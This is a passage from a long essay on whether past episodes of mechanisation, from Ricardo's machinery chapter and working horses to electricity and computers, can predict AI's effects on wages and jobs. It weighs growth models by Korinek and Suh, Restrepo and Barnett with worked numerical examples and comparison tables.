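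Mokyr and colleagues argue that fears of mass unemployment proved wrong because early machines "could only replace a limited number of human activities", while raising the demand for the others and creating new products. Those machines could not read, hear, compare or make quick decisions. Mokyr and colleagues acknowledge that future machines may do these things, and call it "frighteningly plausible" that this time will be different. They still conclude that permanent mass unemployment is very unlikely, partly because nobody can foresee future occupations, and partly because people will keep a comparative advantage in some tasks even if machines get better at most of them. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* takes the worry further, suggesting that once machines replace brains as well as hands, people will have little left to sell beyond "our smiles"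 and whatever thinking computers can't yet do.

Suppose a city installs dial telephones in 1925 and closes its switchboard to 150 young women who would have worked there. If they follow the pattern Feigenbaum and Gross found, about 50 become typists or secretaries, 80 work in restaurants and the rest find other jobs. Now suppose a company also starts selling machines that type and serve at table for less than a woman's wage. The city can learn from 1925 that young people adapt quickly, that older operators don't, and that a depression makes everything worse, but not where the women will go this time, because no machine could type or wait at table in 1925.

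A forecast of mass unemployment combines two claims, one about what machines will soon be able to do and the other about what would happen to jobs if they could do it. Past false alarms are good evidence against the first. The 1964 memorandum overstated what computers could do, so the same claim today deserves some scepticism. Suppose that, before looking at the record, someone saw a 50% chance that machines would soon do nearly all work, and a 60% chance of lasting mass unemployment if they did. The overall chance would be 30%. If the false alarms lower the first figure to 10%, the overall chance falls to 6%. But if machines then begin to do nearly all work, the first figure rises towards 100% and the overall chance rises to about 60%, because none of the earlier alarms tested the second claim.

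## What happens to wages when a machine can do every task?

### Ricardo's machine

No past technology could do nearly every job, so economists have to use theory to work out how such a machine would affect wages. David Ricardo made an early attempt in 1821, when he added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He had long believed that labour-saving machines benefited everyone, apart from the trouble of changing jobs. He now thought they often harmed workers, and he used a numerical example to show how.

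A capitalist owns £20,000. He has £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in food and other necessities, which he pays out to his workers over the year. By the end of the year they have produced necessities worth £15,000. This replaces his £13,000 and leaves him £2,000 to live on, a profit of 10%. One year he sets half of the workers to build a machine while the others carry on as usual. They finish the year with a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. The capitalist is as rich as before, but he still takes his £2,000, so the fund for next year's wages is:

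*£7,500 − £2,000 = £5,500*

The wage fund has fallen by 58%, and the same share of the workers lose their jobs. The remaining workers, using the machine, need to produce only £7,500 a year to cover their own wages and the capitalist's usual £2,000 profit. Total output has halved, but the capitalist has no reason to care because his profit is unchanged.

The example needs some strong assumptions. Employers can pay wages only out of goods that workers have already made, so the year spent on the machine reduces the number of jobs the year after. The capitalist also takes the whole cost of the machine out of this stock at once. Ricardo admitted that he had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear, and that real inventions arrive gradually and mostly absorb new savings. In *Ricardo on Machinery*, Freni and Salvadori (2016) worked out the other conditions his figures require, for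 example that the economy is not growing and that the extra corn the machine helps to produce goes to landlords as rent. If the landlords spend that rent on handmade goods, they create new jobs. In Freni and Salvadori's reconstruction, every £1.10 they spend pays £1 in wages, so extra rent of £8,250 a year would make up for all £7,500 of lost wages.

Ricardo expected a recovery in any case. Machines make goods cheaper, so capitalists can save more out of the same profit and use the savings to hire people. He also opposed discouraging machinery, because owners would move their capital abroad and it would then create no work at home. Capital that stayed would always need some workers, he wrote, since "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men". The recovery he expected depended on machines needing workers, as did the rise in British pay after the 1840s.

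He also mentioned a farmer with 100 men who finds that he does better by replacing fifty of them with horses and giving the horses their food. A century later, engines replaced the horses in turn.

### The working horse

Steam power took over much of the work horses did in the nineteenth century, yet the number of working horses kept rising. In early 1830, before the railway opened, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and by 1833 only one did. But trains could not collect goods from a warehouse or take passengers home from the station, so horses were still needed. By the historian F. M. L. Thompson's count, the number of horses in British transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901, according to Gregory Clark, quoted in *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*. *You are not a horse* (2026), an article by the economist Brian Albrecht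 in the newsletter Economic Forces, reports that American numbers rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920.

Petrol engines were different because they came to do nearly everything a horse did, though this took decades. The first petrol tractors, in the 1900s, were huge and could do little except plough, harrow and drive other machines. The Farmall of 1924 could also weed between rows of growing crops, and rubber tyres later made tractors useful for hauling. Britain had 1.09 million working farm horses in 1901 and still had 784,000 in 1931, according to Vision of Britain's *Generalised Categories for Horses as reported by the Agricultural Census*. In 1940 most American farms had horses or mules but no tractor. By 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left on American farms.

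Clark points out that there was always a wage at which the horses could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for their feed. In America the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930 as tractors spread, but this did not keep horses in work. A horse also needed a stable and a good deal of the farmer's time, and tractors made neither cheaper.

The economist Wassily Leontief predicted in the early 1980s that human work would shrink in importance as the work of horses had. Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2015) quote him in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* and add that someone in the early 1900s could have cited horses' long record of resilience to dismiss worries about their future. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth published a parody that takes Mokyr and colleagues' assurance that workers will always have useful tasks and applies it to horses.

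Unlike horses, people own property, vote and, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee add, can revolt. *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016) quotes Leontief's joke that horses with a vote might have got "the necessary appropriation from Congress". These differences affect whether people would have other income if their wages fell, but they do little to stop wages from falling unless voters restrict the machines.

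Unlike horses, people can learn new work and use tools, which affects their wages. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, notes that farmers still earn a living although food has become very cheap, because machines let each of them grow far more. He also argues that engines beat horses by about the same margin at every task, whereas AI is far better than people at some things and only a little better at others. The history of the tractor does not support this contrast, because early models were good at ploughing but useless for weeding, which kept horses in work until engineers closed the gap. Learning protects people's pay only while they can learn new work faster than machines take it over.

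### How machines could halve the wage

Economists study these possibilities with a production function, a formula for how much an economy makes from the resources it uses. Take a country with a fixed amount of land, where machines can do everything that people do:

*output = land^0.3 × (human work + machine work)^0.7*

The formula adds human and machine work together because each can replace the other. The powers mean that 30% of output goes to landowners and 70% to whoever supplies the work. A person's wage is the output that one more worker would add:

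*wage = 0.7 × output ÷ total work*

Suppose an economy has 100 plots of land, 100 people and no machines. It produces 100 baskets of goods, and each person earns 0.7 of a basket. Then machines arrive that do the work of 900 more people. Total work is now ten times what it was, but the amount of land is the same, so output rises only about fivefold, to 501 baskets. The wage halves to 0.7 × 501 ÷ 1,000, or 0.35 of a basket. There are still buyers for the goods, because the owners of land and machines now receive 466 of the 501 baskets.

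If better methods then double what the country gets from the same land and work, output rises to 1,002 baskets and the wage goes back to 0.7.

Pay fell because the land was fixed. Suppose the country needs buildings instead of land, and can put up as many as it likes. Once it has 1,000 buildings and 1,000 workers, including machines, it is equivalent to ten copies of the original country. Output is 1,000 baskets and the wage is 0.7 baskets, without any improvement in methods. Wages are therefore low only until the country has put up enough buildings.

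| | Land or buildings | Total work | Output | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.70 | 70% |
| Machines, fixed land | 100 | 1,000 | 501 | 0.35 | 7% |
| The same, with doubled productivity | 100 | 1,000 | 1,002 | 0.70 | 7% |
| Machines, half the buildings needed | 500 | 1,000 | 812 | 0.57 | 7% |
| Machines, all the buildings needed | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.70 | 7% |

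Labour's share falls to 7% in every row with machines, whatever happens to the wage. The wage depends on which resources stay fixed and on how fast productivity grows compared with machine work. With fixed land, productivity has to double to keep the wage from falling each time total work rises tenfold. If total work rose tenfold every ten years, productivity would need to grow about 7% a year, several times the 1 or 2% normal in rich countries.

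### Wages below subsistence

Matthew Barnett thinks that a fixed supply of resources will eventually push wages down. He made this argument in early 2025 for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace people in every task, including any new tasks that people invent.

Barnett argues that in the short term, machine workers could multiply faster than the equipment and infrastructure they need. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be an enormous undertaking. This corresponds to the case in the table where a country is short of buildings. But AGI might also speed up construction and invention, so he thinks wages could well rise for many years.

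He is more pessimistic about the long term because invention has to run out eventually. If productivity grew by 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would multiply by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once invention slows, land and energy limit output, and each additional machine worker lowers the wage. In the past, when pay fell below subsistence, people died, and the resulting shortage of workers raised wages. With AGI, the floor on wages is the cost of running a machine, which could be much less than the cost of feeding a person. Computers could also compete with farms for land and make food more expensive. In the example with fixed land, if a person needs 0.2 of a basket to survive and productivity does not rise, wages fall to that level once total work is about 65 times what it was.

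Barnett guesses that wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and about a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. His estimates account for laws that protect human jobs, customers who prefer human workers, and reluctance to trust AI with management. He is not predicting that people will starve, since they could have income other than wages.

Barnett's long-term argument is sound, but we can infer little from it about the next century. Even if productivity grew by 10% a year, it would take about 3,100 years to multiply by 10^129. The real limits may be much closer, but he does not estimate where they are. His odds for the next few decades therefore rest mainly on the short-term argument, which he himself considers uncertain.

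### The point at which people stop being scarce

Barnett's formula assumes machines can already do every task. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how an economy reaches that point, with machines taking over tasks in order of complexity. The economy needs all of its tasks, just as a car needs both wheels and brakes, so the work only people can do becomes more valuable as machines do more of the rest.

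Suppose an economy has 110 tasks, 1,000 machines and 100 workers. When machines can do 88 of the tasks, there are about 11 machines on each of those and fewer than five workers on each of the other 22. Human work is scarce and wages are high. When machines can do 100 tasks, there are ten machines on each, and ten workers on each of the remaining ten. Human work is now no scarcer than machine work. If machines can do another five tasks, the last five need only 50 workers, and the other 50 have to do tasks that machines can also do. No employer will pay them more than it costs to use a machine for the same job, and their competition for the remaining jobs lowers everybody else's pay too.

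The point at which this happens depends only on how many machines there are per worker:

*share of tasks automated at the threshold = machines per worker ÷ (1 + machines per worker)*

With one machine per worker the threshold is 50% of tasks, and with ten it is 91%. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten machines per worker, wages rise until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks. By then, according to their formula, wages are nearly seven times what they would be with no automation. They then fall by about 85%, erasing the gain, before automation reaches 91%. This is a serious problem for the argument from precedent, because in this model a long record of rising wages does not show that the next machine will raise them too.

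Owners also save and build more machines, which moves the threshold further away, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of the race:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise, roughly in step with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
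| AGI in 20 years | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| AGI in five years | All tasks within five years | They collapse after about three years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | They collapse, then start to recover after about nine years |

In the two AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat at a level that, under the simulation's settings, is nearly two-thirds below where they began. They stay flat because the model holds general productivity constant. When Korinek and Suh let machines do research as well, productivity rises rapidly and wages rise ever faster. When they instead add a fixed resource, such as minerals, that earns a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. They did not combine these two changes in one model, so the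 paper is better evidence of what wages depend on than of which outcome is likely.

They also calculate that in the 20-year scenario, a government would have to start slowing automation in about year 14 to keep wages growing. The lost output would be small at first, but would eventually grow to almost everything the economy could have produced.

### Pay measured in computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, looks further ahead, to a time when computers can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing. Pascual Restrepo, who wrote the studies of robots and new tasks with Acemoglu, also sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy or food. Other work, such as hospitality or crafts, he calls supplementary. Computers eventually take over all the bottleneck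 work, although people may do some of it too. A person's wage then settles at the value of the computing that would replace them:

*wage = value of what one unit of computing can produce × units of computing needed to do the person's work*

Suppose it takes 20 units of computing to do an hour of an accountant's work, and each unit could produce $2 worth of something else. Hiring the accountant for an hour frees $40 worth of computing, so the hour is worth $40. At any higher wage, a firm would use computers instead. For supplementary work that computers never take over, the same calculation gives the maximum wage, because computers would do the work if it paid more.

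Output keeps growing with the number of computers, but wages do not, so labour's share of income tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers might one day perform 10^54, to which the brains of everyone alive would add a negligible amount. If computers also do science, his formula implies that wages grow with knowledge, though still more slowly than output. Korinek and Suh's model gives much the same result when machines do research.

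Restrepo nevertheless finds that average wages would be higher than before AGI. If 100 typical workers left the AI economy and set up a village where they lived and worked exactly as before, they would produce what such workers used to earn. If they had been earning less than that in the AI economy, their move would raise total output. But in a competitive economy, firms would already have made any such gain, so the workers' pay in the AI economy must be at least as high as the old wage.

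The proof fails if the village needs something that the AI economy also uses. In the example with fixed land, machines raise the rent on a plot from 0.3 of a basket to 1.5. Ten villagers who farm ten plots in the old way would produce ten baskets and owe 15 in rent. Restrepo accepts this limit, but expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and rents together would still rise, though people who own no land could be worse off.

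His proof also compares AGI with a world in which computers do no work. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, point out that today's economy is already partly automated, so completing the process could still lower pay. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages at full automation equal wages with no automation, which is consistent with Restrepo's proof, but they are 85% below their peak. Neither Restrepo's result nor Korinek and Suh's guarantees that AGI would leave workers better paid than they are today.

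An average can also rise while many people lose. Surgeons earn a premium because no machine can perform surgery, and they would lose it as soon as one could. Restrepo expects such sudden falls if the pace of automation depends on inventing new methods. If it depends on building enough computers, he expects wages to change gradually and total pay to rise throughout.

### Scarce computing and comparative advantage

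Under Restrepo's formula, a shortage of computing would protect wages, because people's work is worth more when the machines that could replace them are expensive. Thompson and colleagues doubt that computing will become plentiful soon. Annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, and the parts on a chip are approaching the size of atoms. Better algorithms can partly make up for this. Thompson and colleagues note that from 2014 to 2023, improvements in algorithms did as much for language models as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have.

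They also suggested that some human skills might need vastly more computing to replicate, because the best AI system had scored 16% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of working out unfamiliar rules, while the average person had scored 62%. That evidence is out of date, since later AI systems have passed the human average. Thompson and colleagues' evidence on costs has held up better. They cite a 2024 study of tasks that computer vision could already do, in which Maja Svanberg and colleagues estimated that employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

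Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade if each specialises in what it gives up least to do, even if one is better at everything. Tabarrok argues that unskilled workers have long competed with people who are better at every job, and their pay has still risen.

Suppose a robot can answer 20 calls or clean four rooms in an hour, and a person can answer five calls or clean two rooms. The robot is better at both. But it gives up five calls for every room it cleans, while the person gives up only two and a half, so the person should clean and the robot should answer the phone. The cost of robots still limits the person's wage. The person cleans half as many rooms an hour as the robot, so nobody will pay the person more than half of what it costs to hire a robot. If robots are scarce and cost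 $60 an hour, the person can earn up to $30. If they are plentiful and cost $1, the limit is 50 cents.

Comparative advantage therefore protects pay only if machines stay expensive. Barnett and readers of Tabarrok's article have objected that guaranteed work might not pay enough to buy food. Farmers got rid of horses even though horses still had a comparative advantage in something.

In his follow-up about horses, Tabarrok accepts that comparative advantage is not enough and adds other arguments. He thinks people and AI are not interchangeable, since employers do not treat even graduates and non-graduates as interchangeable. More AI should then raise how much each person can produce, although the price of what people make could fall faster. He also expects AI to speed up invention, which would raise pay as it has before. He would worry about robots with human-like abilities that replaced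 many workers without adding much to technology or incomes. He thinks this is unlikely, but in Korinek and Suh's simulations it is the case in which wages collapse and stay down.

### Work that people want from people

Some customers want a person to do the work, no matter what a machine can do. Brynjolfsson and McAfee gave plays, sport, teaching and therapy as examples, and thought this was the strongest reason to expect human work to survive. Thompson and colleagues doubt that any amount of computing could replace athletes, because spectators pay to see human struggle and achievement. Restrepo is less convinced, and doubts that parents would refuse a much better AI doctor for a sick child because it lacked "the human touch". Korinek and Suh find that if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything.

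Economic Forces offers a rough calculation of how much income such work could provide. Suppose AI takes over 85% of the economy completely. People spend the other 15% on things like elder care, surgery, skilled trades and live performance, and at least 30% of that spending pays for human work. Labour's share of income is then at least:

*0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5%*

Workers could still earn good wages from a small share of a very large economy. If they receive about 60% of income today, the economy would have to grow about 13-fold before a 4.5% share matched their current earnings. That would take about 16 years at the 18% annual growth in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, but about 88 years at 3%.

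The economist Philip Trammell, whose argument the article reports, doubts that spending on human work would hold up even at that level. AI would keep inventing new things to buy, and going to a concert would take time away from some better AI entertainment. He compares human work to the original Coca-Cola, which once had half of the American soda market but fell below a fifth as new drinks appeared, although many people still liked it.

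In response, Economic Forces cites evidence on what people buy as they get richer. One study estimates that rising incomes explain more than three-quarters of the long shift in spending from farm produce to factory goods and then to services, which employ many people. The economist Alex Imas describes experiments in which people valued a human-made artwork 44% more when others could not have the same one, compared with 21% for an AI-made one. But the evidence on services comes from decades when machines could not provide most of them, and the experiments involved artworks, which very few people make for a living.

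The article also sets too demanding a test. It counts humans as sharing the fate of the horse only if no product contains any human work, and shows that this is unlikely. But demand for horses never fell to zero. American farms still had 3 million horses and mules in 1960, and people still pay for races and rides. Most of the others disappeared because their work was worth less than their upkeep. Human wages could also fall below the cost of living while people still spent plenty on human work.

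Crowding could push wages down even in jobs where customers insist on a person. If machines took over most other work, the people who lost it would apply for the jobs that were left. In Britain, former spinners and many others crowded into handloom weaving, and weavers' pay collapsed while power looms were still rare. Much care and hospitality work is easy to enter, as handloom weaving was. A famous singer faces less competition of this kind. Korinek and Suh find that, when workers in their model differ in ability, a shrinking group at the top could earn more and more while everybody else's pay falls to the return on a machine.

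## How closely does AI resemble earlier technologies?

In the economic models, wages collapse only when machines can do nearly all work. Earlier machines never came close to that, and displaced workers or their children moved into the tasks that were left. This record applies to AI only to the extent that AI resembles those machines.

| | Textile machinery | Steam | Electricity | Computers | AI |
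|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work it takes over | Spinning, then weaving | Heavy work in mines, mills and transport | Driving machines, lighting | Routine typing, filing and calculation | Much of what people do at a screen, little physical work |
| Time to spread | About 60 years for British spinning | About 60 years from Watt's patent to sizeable gains | About 40 years from the first power stations to most American factories | About 15 years from the desktop computer to faster productivity growth | Under three years to reach half of working-age Americans, but for few of their working hours |
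| Who does the new work | People | People | People | Mostly people | People, and increasingly AI |
| Who loses work | Women and children in cottages, then handloom weavers | Coachmen, sailors on sailing ships | Steam-engine crews, lamplighters | Typists, clerks, machine operators | Probably office workers and junior professionals first |
| Society it enters | Poor, few voters, parish relief | Much the same at first | Richer, more voters, little insurance | Rich, with welfare states | Rich countries with welfare states, poor ones without |

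### Many tasks, but few physical ones

The spinning mule could only spin thread. Steam engines and electric motors were used much more widely, but people still had to direct the power they supplied. A single AI system can draft a contract, translate it and write software to file it. The "powerful AI" that Amodei expects would do anything a person can do at a computer, better than the most capable people. A company could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. In January 2026 he thought such AI might be only a year or two away.

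The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks that AI systems can finish about half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In early 2025, the best system could finish tasks of about one hour. A year later, the best could finish tasks of more than ten hours, though the margin of error was very wide because METR had few tasks that long. As Amodei noted in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI now writes most of the software at the big AI companies, though four years earlier it could hardly write one sensible line.

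Programming suits AI unusually well because a computer can test the result. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research on AI, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is weak evidence about most jobs, which don't involve publishing research. But much ordinary work, such as running a school or settling a dispute between two suppliers, also has no quick test of success.

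Even without robots, AI could affect a larger part of the economy than most earlier machines did. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. That is a rough guide to how many jobs software could take over completely, though it includes most teachers, whose pupils may not learn much from a screen, and leaves out the paperwork in mostly manual jobs. Hand spinning, the largest trade that machines destroyed in Britain, had employed about 8% of the population. Of the earlier cases, only farming was as large, and American farming took generations to shrink.

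AI is much further from taking over physical work than other work. Polemic Paine (2026), in *AI and the Fear of Mass Unemployment*, reports a forecast by Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, that AI could equal the top human specialists in nearly all fields by about the end of 2027. Lin thinks the speed of robot building will determine how soon AI reaches manual jobs. According to the International Federation of Robotics, factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024 and had about 4.7 million at work, a little over one for every 1,000 workers in the world. Yearly installations had doubled in about a decade. If manufacturers doubled production every two years instead, they would have built a billion robots by about 2043. A robot that works day and night can replace more than one person, so the effect on jobs might come sooner. But most of today's robots weld or lift in one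 place, and could not clean a hotel room or rewire a house.

Office workers displaced by AI could probably still find manual jobs for some years. In the twentieth century people moved the other way, from fields and factories into offices. Many would have to take a pay cut, and if enough of them applied, they would push down pay for manual work, as newcomers did in handloom weaving.

### How fast AI will spread

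Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882. In 1899, according to the economic historian Paul David, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Early adopters replaced their steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to every machine. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because a factory could then arrange its machines in the order of the work. That usually required a new building, and owners were slow to abandon their old ones. Manufacturing productivity grew by about 5% a year in the 1920s, when most factories had changed over.

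Steam and computers brought their full benefits only after firms had reorganised, and Kishtainy expects the same of AI. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, found that steam, electricity and computers all had large effects on productivity after a delay. He thought a delay "quite plausible" for AI too, according to the University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*.

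The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most developed account of AI based on this history. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products by people and firms each happen at their own speed, and that the economic effects will take decades. In their more recent article with Rishi Bommasani, they call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects arrive.

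One of their examples is medicine, where AI may speed up the discovery of drugs but not the clinical trials. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. The gain from faster discovery follows a rule that computer engineers call Amdahl's law:

*overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of the time AI cannot shorten + share it can shorten ÷ speed-up of that part)*

If AI makes discovery 100 times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.667 + 0.333 ÷ 100), or about 1.5, so patients get the drug after about eight years instead of twelve. Amodei has cited the same law, according to Fortune (2026), to explain why people may remain valuable in jobs that AI mostly automates. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask whether regulators could safely shorten the eight years of testing, for instance through computer simulation. If regulators did, the effects of AI would arrive sooner than past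 delays suggest.

Radiology shows that a profession can survive the arrival of a capable technology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because computers would soon read scans better. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places. The technology was limited, since the early software recognised only particular conditions. But radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and hospitals, insurers and regulators still wanted a doctor to be responsible for the result.

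AI is likely to spread faster than electricity did. Offices already have the computers and connections it needs, so firms don't have to put up new buildings first, and the delays have been getting shorter with each new general-purpose technology. A regular American survey by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that 55% of people aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. Three years after their arrival, the internet had reached only about 30% and the personal computer about 20%. But people used AI for only about 6% of their working hours. Trying a chatbot is like the first step in electrification, when factories replaced the steam engine with one large motor, and the reorganisation of work comes later.

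AI can also do some of the reorganising itself. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI system can write the software that connects it to a company's old records. New firms don't have to reorganise. If an insurer with 10,000 staff takes ten years to rebuild its claims department, a new one with 200 staff and good software may win over its customers in five. Fukui's silk weavers also mostly lost their jobs to competing factories.

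Kapoor and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest in medicine, law and aviation, where rules keep newcomers out and a mistake can do serious harm. It is weakest in translation, illustration and much software work, where customers can switch suppliers quickly. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, thinks the comparison with normal technologies holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as AI that improves itself by doing AI research. Even then, he argues, no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

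### Who would do the new jobs

Schneider and Vipond say the central claim of today's pessimists is that machines will also do the new work that technology creates. Polemic Paine responds with the example of the navvies, the labourers who dug Britain's railway cuttings in the 1830s. If asked how railways would affect employment, a navvy might have predicted that coaching inns would close, but he would hardly have foreseen Thomas Cook's railway excursions, the growth of Blackpool as a resort, or fish and chips in inland towns.

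The navvy's mistake is a good reason to distrust predictions that no new wants will appear, but it is weaker evidence about jobs. Blackpool needed cooks, landladies and ticket clerks because locomotives could not do their work. A firm selling a popular new kind of holiday today could use software for bookings, advertising and complaints from its first day, though it would still need cleaners and cooks. New wants would therefore create manual work for as long as robots lag behind software, but they might create much less of the office work that absorbed many people in the twentieth century.

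AI may be able to take over the new jobs it creates, whereas a power loom could not learn to do its minder's job. Pessimists can already point to one small example. In 2023 companies advertised well-paid jobs for "prompt engineers", who worked out how to word requests to AI systems. Within about two years AI systems had become much better at understanding ordinary requests, and few firms still hired for the job. The number of jobs was tiny, though, and some of the work became a skill that other employees picked up.

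Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of people's work to consist of controlling AI by deciding what it should do, checking it and taking responsibility. This could employ many people if AI remained unreliable. More reliable AI would need less checking, though, and some of the supervision would remain only because the law or customers required a person.

### Who is at risk, and in what kind of society

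Most people displaced by machines in Britain had little money and no vote. AI threatens lawyers, accountants, writers and doctors, and Transformer points out that such professionals are a larger share of the population than ever and have great influence over politics and the media. They also write many of the rules on where machines may be used. Some American states restrict AI legal advice, but call-centre workers and freelance translators have no such protection, just as handloom weavers had none. AI may therefore spread slowly in the professions and quickly in lower-paid work.

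The societies that went through earlier upheavals were poorer than today's rich countries. Britain around 1800 produced something like a fifteenth as much per person as the United States does now, so there was much less to share with those who lost out. It also lacked votes for all, legal trade unions and a modern welfare state, as the journalist Sarah O'Connor points out in the Financial Times' *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* She doubts that wages set under those conditions can help predict wages under ours. She also thinks the data are too patchy to settle the argument, and is perplexed that people who want to know about AI keep exchanging rival wage series.

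O'Connor's main objection is that averages don't record who gained and who lost, or how work changed. When a schoolmaster in Dickens's *Hard Times* asks Sissy whether a nation with fifty million pounds is thriving, she replies that she can't know without finding out who has the money. O'Connor recommends the novels of the period, and Schneider's study of the hand spinners, as better sources. She is right about averages, since the average British wage held up while the weavers' pay collapsed. But Schneider studied the spinners largely by counting them, so more detailed numbers can often show what averages miss. The missing institutions are also a reason to study several countries and periods instead of giving up on history. In *The real risk of AI* (2026), an Engelsberg Ideas interview about her book, O'Connor argues that people still have control over how automation will shape their lives.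 Much of the best evidence for that is historical, including the Factory Acts and the shorter working week.

Governments in rich countries also have a financial reason not to slow AI, even if voters want them to, because stopping the boom might crash the stock market. The historian Adam Tooze, in *Against historic normalization* (2026), repeats a colleague's remark that cancelling the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would not have done that. There is a partial precedent in 1840s Britain, which was heavily invested in railways.

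### The case for reassurance

In May 2026, The Economist made the best short case that history is reassuring. The case rests on Robert Gordon's ceiling of about 2.5% a year for growth in the leading economy. If output per worker grows by 2.5%, the economy can produce last year's output with 2.4% fewer workers. That is small compared with the more than 3% of American workers who leave or lose a job every month, most of whom move to similar work elsewhere. Growth of 10% would raise the 2.4% to 9%, and growth of 20%, the top of Amodei's range, would raise it to 17%. No economy has had to find new work for such a large share of its workers every year.

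The Economist adds that fast change need not hurt workers. In mid-twentieth-century America, jobs at times shifted between industries or occupations at more than twice today's rate, and wages rose quickly. It also says that Britain's mix of jobs hardly changed until the 1850s. That is hard to reconcile with the loss of hand spinning, most of which happened before anybody kept good records of women's jobs.

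Slow growth also doesn't guarantee that few people will lose their jobs. Suppose an economy has 100 workers who each cost $20 an hour, and software can do the work of five of them for $19 an hour each. If employers switch, 5% of the workforce loses its jobs, while employers save $5 an hour in total, or 0.25% of the wage bill. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such technologies "so-so". They replace people without making the economy much richer, so they create little new demand for labour elsewhere. A wave of them would not push growth above Gordon's ceiling.

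The Economist says that the mass unemployment some people predict from AI would be unprecedented, but accepts that it is possible. Unprecedented economic changes have happened before. By Gordon's own figures, income per person in England grew by about 0.2% a year between 1300 and 1700. Anyone in 1750 who assumed that growth could not exceed past rates would have ruled out the modern economy.

But the past is still some guide. After 1750, growth took well over a century to reach modern rates, and Amodei's forecast requires a far more abrupt change. Expecting 10% growth within a few years goes against everything known about leading economies, so it needs strong evidence from AI itself. The growing abilities of AI systems are such evidence, but they have been shown in tests, while Gordon's ceiling describes whole economies.

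The Economist also says that the first signs that would change its mind are growth in American income per person above 2.5%, weak real wages and a jump in profits, followed by heavy job losses in many industries. It expects the worst losses to come in a recession, when firms have to make radical changes to survive. Growth and profits are useful signs, but weak wages may be a poor early warning, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages rise until shortly before they collapse.

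### Which past cases to count

Both sides are estimating how often something happens from a handful of cases. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a simple rule for doing this when nothing else is known:

*chance next time = (past cases where it happened + 1) ÷ (all past cases + 2)*

If none of the four earlier technologies in the table caused lasting mass unemployment, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 ÷ 6, or 17%, chance that AI will. Counting the ruin of the hand spinners as a case raises this to 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. Leaving the hand spinners out and adding six smaller technologies that caused no such unemployment, such as the telegraph and the motor car, gives 1 ÷ 12, or 8%. If only machines that can do nearly every task are relevant, there are no past cases, and the rule gives 1 ÷ 2, which reflects only the lack of historical evidence. None of these figures is a forecast, because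 the rule treats all cases as equally similar to AI, which they are not. The figures differ because they count different cases, and the choice of cases depends on a prior opinion about what AI is.

Garfinkel (2023) writes in *The impact of artificial intelligence* that AI is starting to look like a general-purpose technology, a kind that changes societies profoundly but gradually. Garfinkel adds that if AI eventually replaced human labour in most kinds of work, it would belong with the few revolutionary technologies, and the closest comparisons would be the beginnings of farming and the Industrial Revolution.

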